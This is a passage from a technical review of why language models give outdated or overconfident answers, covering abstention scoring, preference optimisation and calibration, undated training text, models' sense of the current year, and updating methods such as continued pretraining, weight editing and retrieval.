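When models abstain more often, users also lose some correct answers. In the SimpleQA test, Gemini 3 Pro gave 10 fewer correct answers and 19 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least about half as much harm as the loss of a correct answer. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found a similar loss in a test with 50 items. Instructions to abstain stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering when they should have abstained, but both models also declined 10% of the items they could have answered. With so few items, that percentage is only a rough estimate.

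Kalai and colleagues accept that the right penalty depends on the situation. Inventing a meaning for an acronym does little harm, while giving the wrong capacity for a lift could be dangerous. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. Stating a target in the question avoids having to settle on the right penalty, but Kalai and colleagues concede that it makes the test less realistic, because users rarely state one. A model could learn to abstain when told that a wrong answer loses 9 points, but still guess when a user just asks who coaches PSG.

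In OpenAI's summary of the 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer no matter how large the model is or how well it searches. Even as models become more accurate, a scoring rule that rewards guessing will continue to matter for those questions.

### Confident answers that have gone out of date

A confidence target relies on the model's own confidence, so it doesn't prevent an outdated answer that the model is confident in. Suppose that a model's training text ends in September 2022 and that it is 95% sure that Christophe Galtier coaches PSG. If someone asks it in 2026 who the coach is, its own estimate of the expected score for answering is 0.9 under the 50% target, 0.8 under the 75% target and 0.5 under the 90% target. It should therefore answer "Galtier" under all three. Because that answer is outdated, it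 loses 1, 3 or 9 points respectively.

The 95% may have been a good estimate in September 2022. For 2026, the model would have to multiply it by the chance that Galtier still had the job. If about one coach in ten lasts that long, the result is 9.5%, and the model should abstain under all three targets. The penalty encourages this correction, but making it also requires rough estimates of today's date, when the model's information ends and how often clubs change coaches.

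SimpleQA offers little evidence on whether models do this. A typical question asks which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president, and the answer will never change. A test of changing facts would need a regularly updated answer key. With a 90% target, a model that correctly named Luis Enrique in 2026 would lose nine points if graded against a key from 2022, and would score far below a model that abstained.

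## The view that preference data and fine-tuning teach false confidence

Raters' preferences enter a model's training directly, whereas benchmark scores influence it mainly through its developers' decisions. If raters tend to choose "The coach of PSG is Thomas Tuchel" over "It may be Christophe Galtier, but this could have changed," preference optimisation makes answers like the first one more common. In principle, it can make the model use confident wording almost all the time, even if raters prefer such wording only slightly.

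### From comparisons to rewards

A rater's choice between two answers gives only an order, so developers need a way to turn many such choices into scores. The usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a reward r(x, y), and that

P(rater prefers y₁ to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Only the difference between the two rewards matters. If the rewards are equal, raters choose each answer half the time. If 60% of raters prefer the first answer, the odds in its favour are 1.5, and its reward is higher by ln 1.5, or about 0.405.

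The reward model is often a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward r. Training lowers the average of −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). This is cross-entropy loss applied to raters' choices instead of tokens. If raters split 60 to 40 over a pair of answers, the loss is lowest when the preferred answer's reward is 0.405 higher than the other's. The reward reflects how often raters chose an answer, whatever their reasons.

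Developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with high rewards. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, point out what happens if nothing restrains this step. When 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, the model with the highest average reward gives that answer every time. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

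maximize: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y given prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that the starting model assigns to it. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over answers produced by the model in training. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and β sets how strongly training penalizes departures from the starting model.

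The best solution has a simple form, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derive in *Direct Preference Optimization*:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Divided by β, the objective equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*), averaged over prompts. Training does not change Z(x), and the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when π equals π*, so π* maximizes the objective.

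### How 60% becomes 98%

Z(x) cancels out when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Training to the optimum multiplies the model's odds of giving the first answer rather than the second by exp((r₁ − r₂)/β), which equals the raters' odds of preferring the first answer, raised to the power 1/β. Rafailov and colleagues use β = 0.1 by default. If raters prefer a confident stale answer to a hedged one 60% of the time, the model's odds of giving the confident answer are multiplied by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that initially gave the two answers equally often would then give the confident one about 98% of the time.

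| Raters who prefer the confident answer | β | Odds multiplied by | Share of confident answers, starting from 50% | Share of confident answers, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 14% |
| 60% | 0.5 | 2.25 | 69% | 20% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 58 | 98% | 86% |

In the last row, a model that hedged nine times out of ten before training hedges about one time in seven afterward. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this effect preference collapse. They designed a different penalty whose optimum reproduces the raters' split. On Llama-2-7B, it reduced their measure of the mismatch from 2.23 to 1.57.

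A model that reproduced the split would still give the stale answer 60% of the time. Rafailov and colleagues argue for going beyond the split, since a model should not assert a misconception in half of its answers just because half of all people believe it. The same formula can also amplify a preference for correct answers. If 60% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, it brings the correct answer to 98%. The effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether raters respond to an answer's truth or its tone.

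Direct preference optimisation reaches the same target without a reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so Z(x), which would be very expensive to compute, drops out again. What remains is a loss that depends only on the language model and its starting version:

loss = average of −log σ(β log[π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

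Here y_w is the answer the rater chose and y_l the one the rater rejected. With a 60–40 split, the loss is lowest when the expression inside σ equals 0.405. At β = 0.1, this requires the log odds to move by 4.05, which is again a factor of 58. If the data contains only one rater's verdict on a pair, the loss for that pair keeps falling without limit as the two probabilities move further apart. In practice, training stops long before the gap becomes extreme, and the other examples also limit how far the probabilities move. The 98% is the target of training, and real models may end up well short of it.

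### What raters respond to

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers rate 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for overall quality, while a separate group marked the errors in them. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score more than any other error, and factual errors lowered it much less. An honest "I don't know" can look much like a refusal, so raters may mark it down too.

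The researchers then gave five models a hidden instruction to write assertively or cautiously, and compared the factual errors they found themselves with those that crowdworkers found. Their table leaves out refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Texts that crowdworkers marked as containing factual errors | Texts that the researchers marked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
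| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. Each of the researchers' figures rests on only about 60 texts, and the researchers knew what they were testing, but the gap is large. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but many apparently did not, and pay may help explain why. Workers who only rated quality received £0.30 for each pair of texts, which covers less than a minute and a half of work at the median rate of just over £13 an hour.

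Assertiveness and quality ratings also had a correlation of 0.68. This does not show that assertive wording causes high ratings, since better texts may also sound more assertive.

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, tested how an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored differently worded answers to questions about capital cities. Answers with plain openings such as "It's" received an average reward of 4.03, compared with 0.82 for emphatic openings such as "I'm 100% certain it's" and −1.86 for hedged ones such as "I think it's". In the human comparisons used to train that model, raters chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones. Their bias against hedging did not lead them to prefer emphatic texts, which they also chose slightly less often than plain ones.

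The reward model appears to have exaggerated that bias. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means that more than 99% of raters would choose the plain one, far more than actually did. The test used only openings, so the difference may not be the same size for complete responses.

A plain statement can mislead without claiming certainty. Readers will probably take "The coach of PSG is Thomas Tuchel" as certain, for example. When Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the opening of an AI system's answer to a hard question about capitals, the participants relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. When the opening was hedged, they looked the answer up in about 90% of cases.

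Hedging can also count against a correct answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system hedged when its own measure of uncertainty was high. Of its 42 hedges, 29 were on wrong statements and 13 on correct ones. Those correct statements received an average correctness rating of 59.3 out of 100 with hedges and 81.9 without. If similar judgements were used as preference data, a model would lose reward for hedging a correct answer.

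In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of stated confidence by adding a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" to identical answers and giving both versions to reward models. The models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, even when raters had originally rejected the answer. The reward models became much worse at telling which of two answers was better when the rejected answer had the high number and the better answer had the low one.

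Their remedy retrains the reward model to reward high confidence in answers that raters chose and low confidence in answers they rejected. For Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, this cut the gap between stated confidence and accuracy by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training. The method needs no answer key because it treats the raters' choice as a sign of quality, but this is a weakness when facts change. If raters chose "Tuchel", the retrained reward model would reward stating his name with high confidence, whether or not the answer was still correct.

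### A rater who does not check the date

Suppose that a model, when asked who coaches PSG, can answer "Thomas Tuchel" or "Luis Enrique" in the same plain sentence, and that the raters neither know the answer nor look it up. They choose each answer half the time, so both receive the same reward. The factor exp(r/β) in the formula for the optimum is then the same for both, and training leaves the odds between them unchanged. If the starting model favoured Tuchel by ten to one because older articles name him more often, the finished model does too, so preference optimisation has neither created nor reduced the error.

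The outcome is worse when the model sounds more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. A model that has seen both names may hedge on the newer one, which appears in fewer texts, and state the older one plainly. Raters who respond only to tone then reward the outdated answer. Raters who half remember the subject may also choose it because they recognize the name, although the experiments above did not test this.

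A careless rater is also more likely to catch an invented answer than an outdated one. A rater who searches for "Slaven Bilić NK Lokomotiva" will find no report of his appointment. A search for "Thomas Tuchel PSG" turns up hundreds of articles that call him the coach, and the rater has to notice their dates to see that the answer is outdated.

Even carefully checked comparisons go out of date, as answer keys do. If 90% of raters in October 2022 had chosen "Galtier" over "Tuchel", the target of training on their choices at β = 0.1 would be to multiply the odds of "Galtier" by 9 to the tenth power, about 3.5 billion. More accurate raters would therefore make the model favour the old answer more strongly. Developers do reuse old comparisons. For example, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested was trained partly on comparisons that OpenAI had collected for earlier projects on web-based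 answers and summaries. But the ageing effect is an inference from the training method, and none of these studies measured how often it happens or how many preference pairs depend on a fact that can change.

### Which stage damages calibration?

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration. It compares GPT-4's confidence with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using a measure called expected calibration error. This measure groups answers by confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the differences, giving larger groups more weight. For example, a group with 90% confidence and 70% accuracy contributes a difference of 20 percentage points. GPT-4's error rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards, or from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

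That comparison covers post-training as a whole. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, studied its stages separately. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on example answers, then applied reinforcement learning from preferences, and measured calibration on ordinary text, names in Wikipedia articles and MMLU questions. Fine-tuning caused most of the decline in calibration, which generally got worse with each further pass through the examples. The preference stage did not make calibration significantly worse.

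Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of instructions and responses that an OpenAI model generated from 175 human-written tasks, harmed calibration more than fine-tuning on conversations written by volunteers. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because Alpaca's examples are too similar. LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, prevented most of the harm.

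This last finding weakens the case that the preference stage does not harm calibration, because Zhu and colleagues used LoRA for that stage as well. They also started it from a model that fine-tuning had already made less well calibrated, and they used answers ranked by GPT-4 rather than by people. Their result shows that preference optimisation need not make calibration worse, but it doesn't show what happens when developers update all the parameters on human comparisons.

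Other comparisons do find an effect at the preference stage. Leng and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on questions requiring common sense. Two fine-tuned models gave a wide range of ratings, while their preference-optimised versions mostly gave ratings near 10. Zhou and colleagues compared three models from the GPT-3 family. The base and fine-tuned versions hedged more often than they used emphatic wording, while the version trained on human preferences did the reverse.

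These results can all be true, because they concern different kinds of confidence. Zhu and colleagues measured the probabilities inside the model, Leng and colleagues measured the confidence it states as a number, and Zhou and colleagues studied the words it uses. Users normally see only the words, which are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers. Only 2.1% of them were assertive, which fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that raters dislike doubt more than they like emphasis.

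If preference optimisation does distort a model's probabilities, the distortion appears to be reversible. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute it to preference collapse carrying over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not it is right. They fine-tuned four models on 3,000 questions paired with their correct answers and tested them on 2,000 others.

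| Model | Calibration error, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 19.5%, 2.4% | 62.3%, 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2%, 3.8% | 43.4%, 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 15.6%, 5.4% | 62.1%, 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1%, 6.5% | 63.3%, 65.1% |

Calibration also improved on a science test that the models had not trained on, and other language models rated the responses about as highly as before. Dividing the model's scores by a single constant, an older method that leaves its answers unchanged, removed between 42% and 60% of the original calibration error. Both results suggest that the model still has usable information about which of its answers are doubtful after preference optimisation.

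But Xiao and colleagues deliberately chose models with poor calibration. Meta's own release of Llama-3.1-8B was reasonably well calibrated in their tests, so post-training does not inevitably produce overconfident probabilities. They also tested only multiple-choice questions, which always list the correct answer. Fine-tuning the models on the wording of the questions as well as the answers raised accuracy on similar questions to as much as 85% but left a calibration error of 5% to 10%.

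### Fine-tuning on facts the model does not know

Fine-tuning on example answers can also teach a model to invent. If an example contains a fact that the model never learned in pretraining, the model cannot connect the answer to anything it knows. It may learn instead that the right response to an unfamiliar question is to produce a plausible name. Several researchers had suspected this before Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested it in 2024, in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*

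They used Google's PaLM 2-M model and short questions made from facts in Wikidata. Before fine-tuning, they asked the model each question many times, with different example questions in the prompt and some randomness in the choice of tokens. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly, and sorted the others into three grades by how reliably it answered correctly. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, fine-tuned a copy of the model on each, and tested the copies on questions outside the training sets.

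After a few passes through the data, the copies had learned most of the examples that agreed with what the model already knew, but few of the unknown ones. Their accuracy on the test questions was highest at about this point. As training went on, they memorized the unknown examples too, and their test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of unknown examples they had learned. They also got worse at questions that the original model could answer.

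Stopping training early avoided most of the harm, because the unknown examples had little effect until the model had learned them. Removing them from the training set also worked. Including facts the model got right only some of the time produced better overall accuracy than training only on the facts it knew best, perhaps because they teach the model to use facts it knows less well.

The experiment supports a causal claim more directly than most evidence in this area because the training sets differed by design. But its scope is narrower than that of chatbot training, in which developers fine-tune on many tasks besides short factual questions, often for only a few passes. A fact may also count as unknown when the model has stored it but cannot produce it with the prompts used.

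For facts that have changed, the result suggests that fine-tuning is a risky way to update a model. A model whose pretraining text ends in September 2022 has no information about later appointments. Training it on "Luis Enrique coaches PSG" and thousands of similar updates would supply the kind of example that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful. The updates would also conflict with names the model already associates with those posts. Such training might correct some outdated answers but cause more invented ones on other questions. Gekhman and colleagues did not test for this effect, because they did not separate changed facts from obscure ones.

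### When preference training reduces falsehoods

Preference optimisation has also made models more truthful. OpenAI reported in 2022 that InstructGPT made up information missing from the source text in 21% of cases on tasks such as summarising, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT had gone through both fine-tuning and preference optimisation, so the improvement cannot be credited to preference optimisation alone. The 2023 report that documented GPT-4's loss of calibration also showed that post-training greatly improved the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Leng and colleagues found that preference optimisation generally raised accuracy on their six tests but made calibration worse.

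A model can therefore give more correct answers and still become worse at judging which ones are correct. Raters can often recognise a popular myth, or a summary that contradicts the text beside it, without looking anything up. Their choices in those cases carry information about truth, and training amplifies it. But raters would generally have to look up the name of a football coach, so without checking, their choices don't carry the same information about whether the name is correct.

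One way around this is to build preference data without asking raters to judge facts. Katherine Tian, Eric Mitchell and colleagues did this in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023). They had a model write several answers to the same prompt, then used software to split each answer into separate claims and check them against Wikipedia. In each pair, the answer with the larger share of supported claims counted as preferred, and they trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the factual error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama 2's chat version for biographies and 40% lower for medical questions. The same loss function can amplify a preference for confident wording, so these gains suggest that much of the problem comes from the comparisons used in training.

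In a second version, the researchers replaced Wikipedia with the model's own confidence, estimated from how consistently it repeated a claim across many attempts. This version needs no reference text and can discourage claims that the model invents differently each time. Like a confidence target, it offers little protection against outdated answers, because a model may repeat them as consistently as current ones. Checking against Wikipedia can catch outdated answers, but only if the copy was made after the facts changed.

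## The view that training text has no clock

A Wikipedia table of PSG's coaches gives the dates when each one started and left. Most of the text a model learns from has no such dates. A match report from 2019 and one from 2024 may both contain the words "the PSG coach" followed by different names, and neither sentence shows which is newer. Several groups of researchers argue that this mixture leads models to give outdated answers even when the current fact is in the training data.

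### A fact as a function of time

Elbadry and colleagues write their dated lists of holders as a function. For a fact φ, made up of an entity and a relation such as PSG and "head coach", the correct answer on date t is

a*(φ, t) = hᵢ if startᵢ ≤ t < endᵢ

Here hᵢ is the i-th holder, who has the post from startᵢ up to but not including endᵢ. The intervals don't overlap, so each date has at most one correct answer. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) uses a looser version that allows several correct answers at once, which suits posts that two people share.

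The answer to "Who coaches PSG?" is the value of this function today. To give it, a model needs the dates when each coach started and left, as well as today's date. Elbadry and colleagues assume that a model holds each fact as it stood when its training text ended. That is the best case, and the training loss gives little reason to expect it.

### Ninety old passages and ten new ones

Suppose that 100 undated passages in the training text name the holder of an office. Ninety name the former holder and ten name the present one. A model that gives the former holder probability q has an average loss of −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.9. The table gives the loss in nats, the unit for losses calculated with natural logarithms.

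| Probability of the former holder | Probability of the present holder | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.33 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.69 |
| 10% | 90% | 2.08 |

The loss therefore penalizes a model for being current, even though the new fact is in its training data.

If every passage were dated, a model that had learned when the officeholder changed could predict each name with certainty, and its loss would fall from 0.33 to zero. On undated text, a model still gets the lowest loss by matching the proportions of the names, and an undated question resembles that text.

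If writers mention the office equally often every year, a new holder catches up with the old one in mentions only after serving as long. In the example, the former holder could have served nine years and the present one only one, which would leave eight more years to go. The growth of the web shortens the wait, but how much depends on the collection of text. *Mind the Gap* (Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues, 2021) used one set of news articles in which 34.8% of the training text came from the last two years, and another in which only 6.3% did.

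Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) found in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* that about 3.9% of the sentences in their news articles named a year from 2010 to 2018, the period they studied. Some of the other sentences can still be dated, because a date at the top of an article also applies to the sentences below it.

### Missing text and mixed text

Lazaridou and colleagues trained a model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on articles from 2018 and 2019. They trained an identical model on the same amount of text, some of it from those two years. The first model's perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word) was 6% to 16% higher, depending on the collection. The gap widened month by month, fastest for names and numbers. A model 60% larger had lower perplexity overall but fell behind just as quickly.

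They also asked models who held 22 government posts in 2019. The models' training text ended in different years, from 2012 onwards, and accuracy was substantially lower when it ended earlier. These experiments show the effect of missing text, which adding dates to the training text can't fix. Testing the effect of mixing old and new text requires training data that includes the new fact.

Dhingra and colleagues trained versions of Google's T5 model on a million news articles from each year between 2010 and 2018. They trained one version on the sentences alone and another on the sentences with a prefix giving the year, such as "year: 2014". They then had both versions complete statements built from Wikidata whose answers change over time, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ...".

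| Period of the statement | Score without dates | Score with dates |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–18, within the training text | 28.1 | 29.6 |
| 2019–20, after the training text | 19.8 | 22.2 |

The scores measure word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100. The gains are small, and part of them may come from having the year in the question, which the version without dates did not have. In the later period, neither version could name anyone who took over after 2018, and the dated version was better only at carrying over facts that had stayed the same.

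For 2016, the undated version named Michael Bloomberg as head of New York's city government instead of Bill de Blasio, which is a stale answer. For 2011, it named Theresa May, who took office five years later, as head of the British government instead of David Cameron. Mixing therefore favours whichever name is most common in the text, which isn't always an earlier one. For a current question, this will often be someone who held the post for a long time.

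Dates also made the model's confidence more sensible. Dhingra and colleagues took answers that were correct in 2018 and moved the year in the question forward to 2029. The version trained with dates lost confidence faster in facts that had changed before than in facts that had not. A model needs this kind of correction to abstain when asked in 2026 about a coach it last read about in 2022.

### Facts the model has but does not give

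Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model gives old answers to undated questions when it also has newer ones. They built 20,148 questions from Wikipedia tables, each with at least five different answers between 2000 and 2023. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 gave answers that best matched those for 2019, although its training text runs to September 2022.

They then tried to get the model to give answers that were correct as of 2022. One method added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples. Another fine-tuned the model on 5,000 other questions with their 2022 answers but no dates. To bring out facts the model already had, they chose training questions for which it had come closest to the right answer in ten attempts. This choice also avoided most of the unfamiliar facts that Gekhman and colleagues found harmful.

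| Llama 2, 70 billion parameters | Score against 2022 answers | Score against the best-matching year |
|---|---|---|
| Undated question | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Date and examples in the prompt | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 27.9 | 55.4 |

The right-hand column scores each answer by its best match with the correct answers for any year from 2000 to 2023. This score is somewhat generous, because each test question has about 17 different answers and a partial match earns credit. But it barely changed while the score for 2022 rose by about 60%, which suggests that the model gave current answers in place of old ones and learned few new facts. Fine-tuning on answers from randomly chosen years had no such effect, so practice with the question format does not explain the gain.

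This is the best evidence that undated text causes some stale answers, but it also shows the limits of that explanation. Even after fine-tuning, the model's score for 2022 was only half its score for the best-matching year, and it was easier to shift the model's answers to 2019 than to any later year tested. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of text about recent facts, but they could not inspect Llama 2's training data to check.

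*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (Mosolova and Seddah, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 30 newer open models, which did better on quiz questions about older periods. Subject matter may explain part of that result, since the models were also weak on films, music and celebrities.

### Two current years in one model

Training text carries a trace of time in its verb tenses, from which a model can learn roughly when the text ended. Van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues at Stanford University found this in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026). They gave models the words "In 1960 there", repeated this with other years, and compared the probabilities of the next word. The tense-based year is the first for which "is", "are" and "will" together are more probable than "was" and "were". In 13 base models, it was on average within 0.85 years of the end of the pretraining text.

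They compared this with the average year a model gave in response to ten direct prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?"

A model learns the two years at different times. Van Adrichem and colleagues tracked this in OLMo 2, which is pretrained in two stages. The tense-based year of the 7-billion-parameter version was 2022 after the first stage and 2024 after the second. Counting the verbs that follow "In [year] there" in samples of the training text gave 2020 and 2024, respectively. The model evidently learned the pattern from the text.

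The stated year was unstable until the model was fine-tuned on example answers. At the end of pretraining, the 1-billion-parameter version's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the ten prompts. After fine-tuning, its answer was always 2023.

To find out why, the researchers repeated the fine-tuning with altered examples. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 every time. When they instead added 200 to all four-digit numbers, it answered 2223. Fine-tuning itself therefore made the answer consistent, and the years in the examples determined which year the model gave.

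Neither year matches the date of the model's facts. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked for the most recent instance of 18 recurring events, such as the last city to host the Summer Olympics, wording each question three ways. The OLMo 2 base models gave the answer that was current when their training text ended for only 4% of prompts. They gave a real but older answer for 81% and an invented one for 15%. After fine-tuning, the models declined to answer 54% of the prompts, and the share of current answers rose to 25%.

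A base model can use the present tense for 2023 and still name an Olympic host from years before. Its choice of tense seems to depend more on the digits of the year than on knowledge of events. Given "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", the models continued in the past tense, although those Games took place in 2026, after their training text ended. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers found that a single direction in the activations (the numbers the model computes as it reads) controls the choice of tense. Swapping the values along this direction between two years also swapped the tenses. The researchers found no comparable mechanism that worked across different ways of asking for the current year.

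### Attempts to change the year

Van Adrichem and colleagues then tried to move both years to a chosen target. They put "The current year is ..." in the system prompt, the instruction that a developer places before the user's question. They also fine-tuned models on examples with shifted years and edited the weights directly. The table shows the results for two of the targets with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

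| Method | Target 1988: stated, tense-based | Target 2041: stated, tense-based |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | 1988, 2022 | 2041, 2024 |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | 1988, 2020 | 2041, 2040 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | 1988, 2023 | 2041, 2020 |
| Weight edit aimed at the tense | 2023, 1988 | 2023, 2041 |

In tests of 351 target years from 1900 to 2250, putting the year in the system prompt correctly changed the year the model stated in 94.6% of cases and the year implied by its use of tense in 1.7%. This model had been fine-tuned with a year in the system prompt. Without that fine-tuning, the stated year was right only about half the time.

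Fine-tuning on shifted years brought the year the model stated to within a year of all eight targets, but the year implied by its verb tenses matched the target exactly in only one case. The tense-based year was within three years of the target for 2017, 2029 and 2041, and returned to about 2020 for distant targets. Edits aimed at the tense brought the tense-based year within six years of every target but left the stated year at 2022 or 2023.

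The 1.7%, or 6 of the 351 targets, makes the problem look worse than it is in practice. The tense-based year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six correct results must lie in that range. It contains only twelve targets, so half of them came out right. Some of these may be luck, but a developer whose model's text ends in 2023 needs to move the year to 2026, not to 1900. Results also vary between models, as the prompt moved the tense-based year correctly for 53.3% of targets with Qwen3.5-27B but for less than 40% with every other model.

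The study did not test whether factual answers changed along with either year, so it doesn't show that they are as hard to change as the tense-based year. Telling a chatbot the date will usually correct what it says about the date, but doesn't guarantee that it will name the current coach. A date in the prompt helped bring out newer facts both in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues and in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, but it can do this only for facts the model has learned.

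### Training on dated text

The most direct remedy is to restore dates to the training text, as Dhingra and colleagues did with their prefixes. The benefit grew with model size, from nothing in their smallest model to 2.1 points in one with 11 billion parameters. News articles suit the method because their web addresses or page code often contain a publication date. Many other pages have no date, and a publication date can mislead when an article describes an earlier event.

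*TiMoE* (2025) builds time into the model's structure by combining language models specialized in different periods and switching off any that cover periods after the question's date. On questions whose answers change, it scored about 3% higher than ordinary models of similar size and gave fewer outdated and irrelevant answers. Switching off later models helps most with questions about the past. For a question about today, all the models stay on, so the system still has to favour the newest one.

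Other developers train a separate model for each year. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) uses two such series. ChronoGPT has 26 versions, whose training text ends on 31 December of each year from 1999 to 2024, and DatedGPT has 12 versions, covering 2013 to 2024. A strict end date is useful for testing because it keeps later facts out. But it does not mark which earlier facts are still true, so the problem of the 90 old passages remains.

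### Continuing to train

A developer can also keep training an existing model on newer text, though the usual worry is that it will forget what it learned before. When Lazaridou and colleagues kept training their model on new articles, its perplexity on newly common words fell from 110 to 66, but it got much worse at predicting older text.

More recent results are better. In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), six models were trained further on text from after their original data ended. They forgot little, and five of the six also improved on questions about the earlier period. The balance between gains and losses depended mainly on the quality of the new text. *TiC-LM* (2025) tests this approach on a larger scale, giving a model 114 successive snapshots of the web one at a time, and notes that forgetting old snapshots isn't always harmful.

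When a fact changes, a model should forget some of what it learned. It should stop naming Tuchel as PSG's current coach but still name him as the coach in 2019. This is hard to achieve without dates, because training that makes "Luis Enrique" more probable after "The PSG coach is" makes "Tuchel" less probable, whichever year the user means. New snapshots of the web also contain many old pages, so some of the "new" text will still name Tuchel.

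Date prefixes ease this conflict. Dhingra and colleagues updated their models on a mixture of articles from 2019 and from earlier years. The model without date prefixes got better on 2019 but worse on 2010–18. When half the examples were from 2019, the model with prefixes needed only 10,000 training steps to match one trained from scratch for 300,000, and it got barely any worse on the earlier years.

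### Editing single facts

Weight editing changes one fact without further training on large amounts of text. ROME, which van Adrichem and colleagues used for the stated year, makes a small change to one layer so that a given phrase leads to a new answer. MEMIT, a related method they used for the tense, makes many such changes at once. Both methods treat a fact as having one answer. Replacing "Tuchel" with "Luis Enrique" overwrites the old answer, but a fact that depends on time needs an end date for the old holder and a new interval for the next.

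An edit may also fail to update related facts. In the tests on the current year, an edit that made a model state the year as 1988 left it using verbs as if the year were 2023. Similarly, a model edited to name Luis Enrique as PSG's coach might still give the previous coach's nationality when asked where the coach comes from.

Scale is a further difficulty. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had tested editing only on small or artificial sets of facts. The first version of the paper's own test has more than 500,000 questions with answers, built from real changes to Wikidata. Akshat Gupta and colleagues had reported in 2024 that models edited with ROME and MEMIT, one fact after another, gradually forgot the earlier edits and then abruptly lost other abilities.

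Editing also requires someone to find out which facts have changed and what the new answers are. A developer who has that information can put it in the prompt instead. Lazaridou and colleagues tested this by asking models questions about news articles from 2009 and including the article with each question. A model whose training text ended in 2008 got the same score as one whose text ran to the end of 2009.

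## The view that the failure lies in not looking things up

In the test by Lazaridou and colleagues, putting the right article in the prompt made up for a year of missing training text. A chatbot with web search can find such an article. On this view, an outdated answer about a current fact is mainly a fault in the system around the model. The model's parameters still hold the old fact, but the user sees it only if the system doesn't search or searches badly.

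### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

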